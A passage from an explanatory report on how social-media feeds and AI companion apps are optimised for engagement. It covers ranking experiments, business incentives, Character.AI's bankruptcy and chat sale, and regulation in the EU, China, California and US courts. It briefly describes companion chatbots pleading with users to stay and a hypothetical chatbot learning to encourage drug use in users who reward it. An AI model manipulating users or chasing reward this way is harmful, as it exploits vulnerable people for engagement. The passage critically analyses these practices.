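The effect on engagement is less clear. The earlier version found no significant change, but the published paper reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. They also reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. Some loss of engagement seems likely, because *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) found that hiding toxic posts for six weeks reduced both time spent and the number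 of advertisements people saw.

The effect of a new ranking depends on which posts it moves. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a 2020 experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, in which researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. People saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of a much narrower category, which may be why they found an effect.

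Feed ranking can also change what people believe about one another. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which an engagement-based feed made people think their network was more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. A more diverse feed reduced exposure to such posts and made these estimates more accurate.

### Bridging-based ranking

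Instead of demoting bad posts, a feed can promote good ones. Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on opposing sides of a divide both value. One simple version scores each post by its approval on the side that likes it less. Here is an invented example, with equal numbers of readers on each side:

| Post | Valued by the left | Valued by the right | Average | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
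| Mocks a conservative senator | 80% | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| Explains a plan to reopen a rural hospital | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A feed that ranks posts by average approval puts the joke first, while a bridging feed, which favours posts that both sides approve of, puts the post about the hospital first. But bridging would also rank an accurate report of the senator taking bribes low if only the left wanted to read it. A platform that used bridging for everything would therefore make it harder for people to hold their own side to account.

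Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ranking algorithms, three based on bridging and two on other ideas. They chose three of the five through a competition among researchers. Their browser extension worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months around the 2024 American election, and the analysis covers 9,386 people.

| Algorithm | What it did |
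| --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions |
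| Add News | Inserted articles from 95 credible and politically varied news sources, matched to the user's interests |

Only Diverse Approval is a bridging algorithm in the sense of the hospital example. The first two algorithms look for a constructive tone, which a post could have even if only one side likes it.

Taken together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarisation, which is how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other's, by 0.027 standard deviations. If you picked one person with an altered feed and one with an ordinary feed at random, the first would be less polarised about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the altered feeds had no effect. On the 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party.

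An effect this small could be due to chance, especially as the researchers tested ten main outcomes. With ten independent tests and no real effects, there is about a 40% chance that at least one result will be statistically significant at the usual threshold. But the estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, and the effect is similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found, so a small real effect seems more likely than not.

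The evidence for bridging in particular is weaker. Only two of the five algorithms reduced polarisation significantly on their own: "Add News" (by 0.044) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (by 0.042). "Diverse Approval" did not, but the experiment was too small to show that any of the five was better than the others, so bridging may still work.

Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues argue that the increase on X shows a platform's current ranking isn't always the best, even for its own business. They don't know why X was different.

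People were slightly less positive about their experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this difference, perhaps because news is often unpleasant or because these algorithms inserted posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. Wellbeing didn't change, and neither did knowledge of the news, even for people whose feeds had extra news.

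The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that even a small effect is worth having, because a platform could apply it to everyone indefinitely. One-off interventions such as conversations reduce polarisation more, by 5.4 points on average, but their effects wear off. This is a reasonable argument for a change with little downside, though the slightly worse experiences count against it.

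### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic content made people's mental health worse. The study used an extension that hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if at least a third of human raters would probably call them toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that they might drive someone out of a discussion. The posts below moved up to fill the space. This cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to almost nothing.

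After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher among people for whom the extension had hidden toxic posts. The difference was 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12.1 percentage points. About 31% had such symptoms at the start.

Hiding any posts shortens a feed and might disrupt it, so half of the control group had posts hidden at random, at about the same rate. If disruption were what raised symptoms, these people should have got worse too. Their symptoms were 0.08 standard deviations lower than those of people with untouched feeds, a difference small enough to be chance. Hiding toxic posts raised symptoms by 0.20 standard deviations compared with hiding random ones, so something about the toxic posts themselves seems to matter.

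Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think people lose company when toxic posts are filtered out of their feeds. A cousin's rude post about the election is unpleasant, but it also shows what the family is arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations with the filter on. The effect on symptoms was larger for people who saw more posts from ordinary personal accounts. It was close to zero for political independents and for heavy users of Reddit, where people mostly gather around topics instead of friends. Toxic political posts agreed with the user's own side far more often than they opposed it, so the filter may have removed people's allies along with their opponents.

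This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers randomly assigned the filter, not the number of friends in people's feeds, and people with many friends in their feeds may differ in other ways. The loneliness figure is also fragile. It comes from only the second of two rounds of the experiment, with 342 survey responses from about 170 people. Including the first round's later survey reduces the figure to 0.21.

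The main result also calls for caution. Only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled entered the main analysis. Dropout was unrelated to group, but those who stayed may not be typical. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.25. The estimate is also surprisingly large compared with an earlier experiment the researchers cite, in which giving up Facebook for four weeks improved wellbeing by 0.09. They reply that quitting has several effects that partly cancel out, including relief from comparing oneself with others. That is possible, but an effect this large needs a second study before anyone redesigns a feed around it.

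Stray and colleagues found no change in wellbeing over a longer period, although one of their algorithms also moved toxic posts down. The difference might arise because people can still reach a post that has been moved down, but not one that has been hidden. The momentary relief that Piccardi and colleagues found could also be real even if people become lonelier over six weeks.

Moderation may still be justified, because the people whom hateful posts target have interests too, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite evidence that reducing such posts can reduce hate crimes. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, and moderating posts from friends more lightly than posts from celebrities and institutions.

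### Letting people choose the algorithm

Users could also choose the whole ranking algorithm. Some members of Stray's team are building open-source recommenders to offer users of the social network Bluesky a range of feeds. Having a choice only helps if people can tell which algorithm serves them better.

*Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) compared two ranking algorithms using lotteries instead of posts, because a lottery's value to a person is easier to calculate. The study first measured how 284 people felt about risk. In each round, they picked one lottery from a ranked list of ten, with prizes of $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the person. The other also favoured lotteries that cost the imaginary platform less. People used each algorithm for ten rounds, knowing them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

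With the second algorithm, they chose lotteries worth about $0.70 less on average. Schleef then gave everyone a dollar, which they could keep or spend on a better chance of getting the algorithm they preferred for another ten rounds. Spending the whole dollar raised that chance from 50% to 100%.

People paid an average of $0.14 towards the better algorithm, so overall they preferred it, but the amount each person paid was almost unrelated to how much they stood to gain. On money alone, they should have paid nothing. Only one round counted towards the bonus, so a full dollar bought an extra 50% chance of gaining $0.70, which is worth $0.35. The better ranking didn't save them time either, since they took about 18 seconds per choice with both algorithms.

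Choosing between feeds could be easier or harder than the choice Schleef's participants faced. They had no description of the algorithms, and a label such as "fewer political arguments" would have helped. But they could see the odds of every lottery, while people choosing a feed can't see how worthwhile an evening on it will be. People may also pick the feed that is most enjoyable in the first ten minutes, as they did with articles in Khambatta and colleagues' study. A choice of algorithms is worth offering, but the default will still matter most if few people change it.

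### Measuring long-term value inside a platform

For that default, the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes a ranking that serves people's considered, forward-looking preferences. Where users have set no preferences, it suggests looking at which accounts they follow, which Milli and colleagues used as the baseline for their Twitter audit. A platform can also survey some users and predict how the rest would have answered, or bring together a small group to work out in depth what the feed should aim for and then apply their conclusions more widely.

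The institute's main condition is that any prediction of long-term value must be supported by what users, or at least a representative group of them, have explicitly said they want. Clicks aren't enough, so a company can't simply rename its engagement score "long-term value". The company can still choose the survey questions, though, so the independent surveys of regret mentioned earlier would be a useful check.

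To find out whether the new ranking achieves its aim, the platform could randomly keep some users on the old ranking for a year, then ask both groups whether they regret the time they spent on the feed. Platforms already keep long-running comparison groups like this to judge their teams' work. A year allows time for the novelty to wear off and for slower effects, such as loneliness, to appear.

Such a group would need to be large if effects are as small as Stray and colleagues found. To detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations reliably, a platform would need about 17,400 answers from each group. If one person in 50 replies, it would have to ask 870,000 people in each. Most university researchers could not survey that many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users easily could. The company should also contact people who have stopped using the app, since they may have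 the most regrets.

### What outsiders can't test

*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), CSMaP's commentary on Piccardi's study, points out that large experiments on a platform usually need the platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get. Browser extensions avoid this problem and let researchers test changes a company might never approve. But they work only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. They also start from the posts a platform has already selected, so they can't search the rest of its posts for better ones.

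A more basic limit of these experiments is that they change the feeds of only a few thousand people. When Stray's extension moved an angry post down one woman's feed, her friends still saw it and its author still gained from writing it. If a platform made the same change for everyone, people who saw fewer hostile posts might share fewer, and insults might no longer help politicians. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to reduce polarisation further.

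They could be right, but authors also adapt in unwelcome ways. After Facebook began rewarding comments in 2018, publishers and political parties learned to provoke them. A feed that rewards compassionate wording might attract a lot of insincere compassion, and an experiment can't detect this if no author knows about the new ranking.

A change to a whole platform might even reverse the result on loneliness. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment, participants couldn't see arguments that their friends could still see and join. If the platform hid those posts from everyone, participants would miss less and might not feel left out. But friends might also have less to talk about, which might make everyone lonelier.

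Even a company's own comparison groups don't fully solve this, because users in both groups see posts by the same authors and talk to one another. The company could get closer by changing the ranking for everyone in some cities and for nobody in others. Most friends would then have the same kind of feed, and local authors would have a reason to adapt. But there are far fewer cities than users, and a local election or a factory closure could affect a whole city, so the company would need many cities and a long trial to detect effects this small.

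## Can companies, regulators and courts change what these systems optimise for?

A company that ran such a trial and found a better ranking might still keep the old one if it earned more. How a company makes money partly determines what it can afford to optimise for.

### What each source of revenue rewards

Advertisers pay for each advertisement people see, so revenue grows with the time people spend on the app. A subscription brings in the same amount whether someone uses the app for ten hours a month or sixty, so it rewards companies for getting people to sign up and not cancel. In-app sales reward companies for finding the moments when people will pay for something.

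In an invented example, a chatbot costs 5 cents an hour to run. A light user talks to it for 10 hours a month and a heavy user for 60. The light user also likes buying extras.

| Source of revenue | Monthly profit from the light user | Monthly profit from the heavy user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising at 15 cents an hour | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| Subscription at $10 a month | $9.50 | $7.00 |
| Extras at $1 each (the light user buys 12, the heavy user 2) | $11.50 | −$1.00 |

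Advertising gives the company a reason to turn the light user into a heavy one, which would lose it $2.50 a month under a subscription. But subscriptions don't make a companion app safe, because users also keep paying when they feel guilty about leaving or can't find the "cancel" button.

In-app sales can reward a company for annoying its users and then selling them relief. Character.AI has an in-app currency called Charms that buys image generation and passes to avoid advertisements, according to ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline*. These passes are worth more to users when the advertisements are more irritating.

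Advertising could also change what a chatbot writes. A feed places advertisements between posts, but a companion chatbot could recommend a product in the middle of a personal conversation. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a parent warned of promotions inside "conversations that feel like friendship or guidance".

Companion companies have chosen different business models. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* describes Replika as relying more on subscriptions and earning more per user. Chai earned about $40 million a year from more than 10 million users, or at most $4 each, and kept its costs down partly by using smaller models.

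### Why one company may lose by changing alone

Suppose two feeds compete for the same users in the evening. Both send late-night notifications, and each earns $10 million a month. The table shows what one of them would earn under each combination of choices, again with invented figures.

| | Rival keeps the notifications | Rival stops them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company keeps them | $10 million | $12 million |
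| Company stops them | $7 million | $9 million |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns $3 million more by keeping the notifications. If a law stopped both companies from sending them, each would lose only $1 million, because people would go to sleep instead of switching to the other feed. That loss still gives both companies a reason to lobby against the law.

Real losses may be smaller. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested changed daily use by less than half a minute on each platform. Facebook's experience with extra notifications suggests that a patient company might even gain in the long run.

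### The Character.AI case

Character.AI did make one change on its own when it closed its main product to children. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021. Its users create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In 2025 it had about 20 million monthly users and made most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly subscription, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

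In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes a breakdown closely tied to Setzer's romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot character. His mother sued the company behind the chatbot, and other families later brought cases over their children's deaths or self-harm. The company argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' words. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the mother's case continue.

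The company settled several of the families' lawsuits in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app's design had caused the harm. States have also taken action, including Kentucky, whose Attorney General alleges in a complaint that the characters were designed to entice children in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing".

In October 2025 Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, and a full ban began on 25 November, according to Sacra. The company described these steps as "more conservative than our peers" in many respects. Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that many teenagers were unhappy about losing their characters.

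On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a procedure that lets an American business keep running while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it said it would shut the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application that blames high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the filings also describe the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

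The figures support that description. The company's monthly spending on computing was $13.8 million in 2024, $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in the first eight months of 2026. Its highest monthly revenue from all sources was $5.3 million. It added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but was still losing $8–9 million a month in August 2026.

The figures show that the conversations cost more than they earned, but they don't separate the effect of excluding teenagers from the effects of lawsuits, competition and expensive computing. They don't prove that engagement is unprofitable or that protecting children ruins a company. Koebler also argues that many AI companies have similar costs, and that the larger ones survive by raising more money or by using profits from advertising elsewhere.

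### Who gets the conversations?

Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property, which served as an opening bid that others could try to beat. A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, then made an opening offer of $10 million for the app itself, including its user accounts and chats. The judge allowed the offer on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The backer was the investment firm Octave Advisors.

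A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026). They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. Some chats were about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The attorneys general said the proposed terms wouldn't require a buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies, delete data when users asked or refrain from reselling it.

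Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence, which doesn't include the app or the chats, for $20 million. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says the buyer will keep the platform running and won't receive any accounts of users under 18. The announcement also denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer.

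The judge will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' objections, but the buyer would still get the chats of adults and of any children who had lied about their age.

The chats could also affect what the app optimises for. Chai trained its reward model on similar logs, so a new owner could use Character.AI's logs to learn what keeps people talking. It could also use them to find and fix faults. The company says the buyer is committed to its safety and privacy standards, but a later owner could drop those standards unless the court makes such promises binding.

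### The European Commission's findings

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates, including risks to mental health. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In 2026 it issued three preliminary findings about feeds. Companies can answer such findings before the Commission makes a final decision, which may take a year or more.

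In its February finding, the Commission objected to TikTok's "addictive design", citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. It found TikTok's existing screen-time limits inadequate. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

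In July the Commission raised similar objections to infinite scroll and autoplay on Instagram and Facebook. It found that their owner, Meta, hadn't done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, including children's. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) describes the finding as a demand to remove the features.

The November finding covered in more detail how the feed chooses videos. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when it is about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole" and says it can harm the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok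 rejected the finding as "fundamentally inaccurate".

This finding comes closest to challenging what the system optimises for. A recommender that predicts watch time will tend to show sad videos to someone who watches them to the end, whether they comfort him or make him feel worse. But feeds that optimise for other things can create rabbit holes too. If a lonely teenager says in a survey that she wants more videos about loneliness, a feed based on stated preferences will supply them.

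### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union also bans some manipulation by AI outright. Article 5 of its AI Act has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban applies only if a system meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
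2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It also applies only when the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

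The teasing farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment would probably fall outside the main ban. It may meet the first three conditions, but it kept people for only 82 seconds longer than a kind goodbye did. The Act's introductory text allows for harm that builds up over time, but a regulator would have to show that harm. The four-week trial of warm chatbots wouldn't be enough evidence, because it found no average harm to emotional health.

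A chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in users who reward it would be a much better candidate. Its developer might say that nobody had manipulated anyone "purposefully". The second condition weakens that defence because it covers effects as well as aims, but lawyers could still argue about whether the first condition is met.

### Rules for companions in China and California

China's rules on AI companions, written by the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies, took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", but not to customer service, education or work tools (Lu, 2026, *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*). Companies must detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis, limit excessive use and give users control over their data.

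A draft from December 2025 was more direct. It barred companies from adopting the replacement of social interaction, control of users' psychology or inducement of addiction as design goals. It also barred companions from obstructing users who want to leave. Lu's summary of the final rules doesn't mention either provision.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. A company must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material, and it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

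An early version of the Californian bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop AI companions from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The law allows a companion to tell an adult "before you go, I want to say one more thing" every night, as long as the adult knows it is an AI.

### What American juries decided

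American law largely protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, so plaintiffs have argued instead that the design of the apps harmed them. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

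A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, in a case about children's safety on its platforms. The case was partly about what Meta had told the public, so it is weaker evidence that courts will penalise engaging design.

The Los Angeles award is tiny for companies of this size, but thousands of people have filed similar claims. If 1,000 of them won the same amount, the total would be $6 billion. The jury decided whether negligence was a substantial cause of one person's harm, so the verdict doesn't settle whether these apps are medically addictive or how much they harm young people in general. Each new plaintiff would have to prove their own case.

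### Which rules could a company meet without changing its target?

These measures regulate five different things: features, disclosure, methods of influence, outcomes and the target itself. Some of them combine two or more.

| Measure | What it mainly regulates | Could a company comply and still maximise engagement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission's objections to infinite scroll and autoplay | Features | Yes |
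| California's notices and break reminders | Disclosure and features | Yes |
| China's duties to limit excessive use and handle crises | Features and outcomes | Yes, within the limits |
| AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation | Methods and outcomes | Yes, if the system avoids the banned methods or causes no significant harm |
| Commission's "rabbit hole" finding | Outcomes, through the recommender | Perhaps, with limits on repeated content |
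| American damages | Outcomes | Yes, if paying costs less than changing |
| China's draft rule on design goals | The target | Not if the goal is dependence, but a goal of "satisfaction" might pass |

A company could therefore comply with almost all of these rules and still train its system to increase use. But the rules could reduce the harm to users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, one of the moreish feeds gave the user 4 points of benefit while she was interested, then took away 3 by showing her an average of three more items after she had had enough. If compulsory pauses cut those three items to one, her total benefit would rise from 1 to 3.

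The pauses would also change which kind of feed produces the longest sessions. If making a feed more moreish could add only one item to a session, a company that still maximised session length would do better to hold people's interest for longer. It might also pad out the feed, which the pauses do less to prevent.

A reminder that people can swipe away may have no effect, or even increase use, as sleep reminders on a Chinese video platform did. Regulators should require companies to test such features against a comparison group before counting them as protection.

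Disclosure rules do the least to change what these systems optimise for. People become attached to AI companions even when they know they are software, as many users say. Disclosure would help more if companies had to publish what they reward their systems for and which results decide whether a version launches. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders, but those parameters don't show why managers chose one version over another.

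That gap would also weaken a ban on engagement targets. A company could delete watch time from its ranking code and still launch only the changes that bring people back more often. To enforce the ban, a regulator would need to see records of experiments and launch decisions as well as the code. Even then, it would have to decide when counting return visits is ordinary business practice and when it amounts to seeking dependence.

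Rules on outcomes avoid that problem, because they leave the company to work out how to prevent the harm. But they only work if someone can measure the harm and show what caused it, which researchers have struggled to do for AI companions. Enforcement also tends to come late. The Los Angeles plaintiff, for example, was an adult by the time a jury heard about her childhood.

### Objections to regulation

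Free expression is the most serious legal objection in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression, but it did not decide whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, with no standards of their own. A pure engagement ranking may therefore have less protection than one that reflects a platform's judgement about what is worth reading. If courts take that view, they might uphold a law against certain engagement targets even though they would strike down one requiring "better" posts.

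Wellbeing rules also carry a political risk, because a government that can tell a platform to promote wellbeing can decide that criticism of the government is bad for people. The Cyberspace Administration, which helped write China's companion rules, also censors the country's internet. Rules on autoplay or on how a companion says goodbye give officials much less power over opinions than rules on which posts a feed should favour.

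**Vague standards** such as "excessive use", "emotional dependence" and "significant harm" also give officials power, and make it hard for companies to know what is legal. Four hours a day with a companion might be too much for one person and a comfort to someone who can't leave the house. A cautious company might respond by removing every warm phrase or excluding whole groups of users. But precise rules are easier to get around. If infinite scroll were banned, a company might just add a "next" button after every hundred videos. A regulator could combine a few precise bans, such as one on obstructing people who try to leave, with a broader duty to test for harm.

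Adults who benefit from these systems could lose something they value. Lu describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who likes her AI speaker because it never gets impatient when she repeats a question. Strict age checks could also require adults to hand over identity documents before discussing private problems with a chatbot.

This objection is strongest against bans on companions and fixed limits on adults' time. It is weak against a rule that stops companions from pleading with people to stay, because Chen could keep a patient speaker that lets her leave. A rule that made companions too expensive to run could still take hers away. Character.AI has warned that it might shut down, so users can lose a companion even if no regulator bans it.
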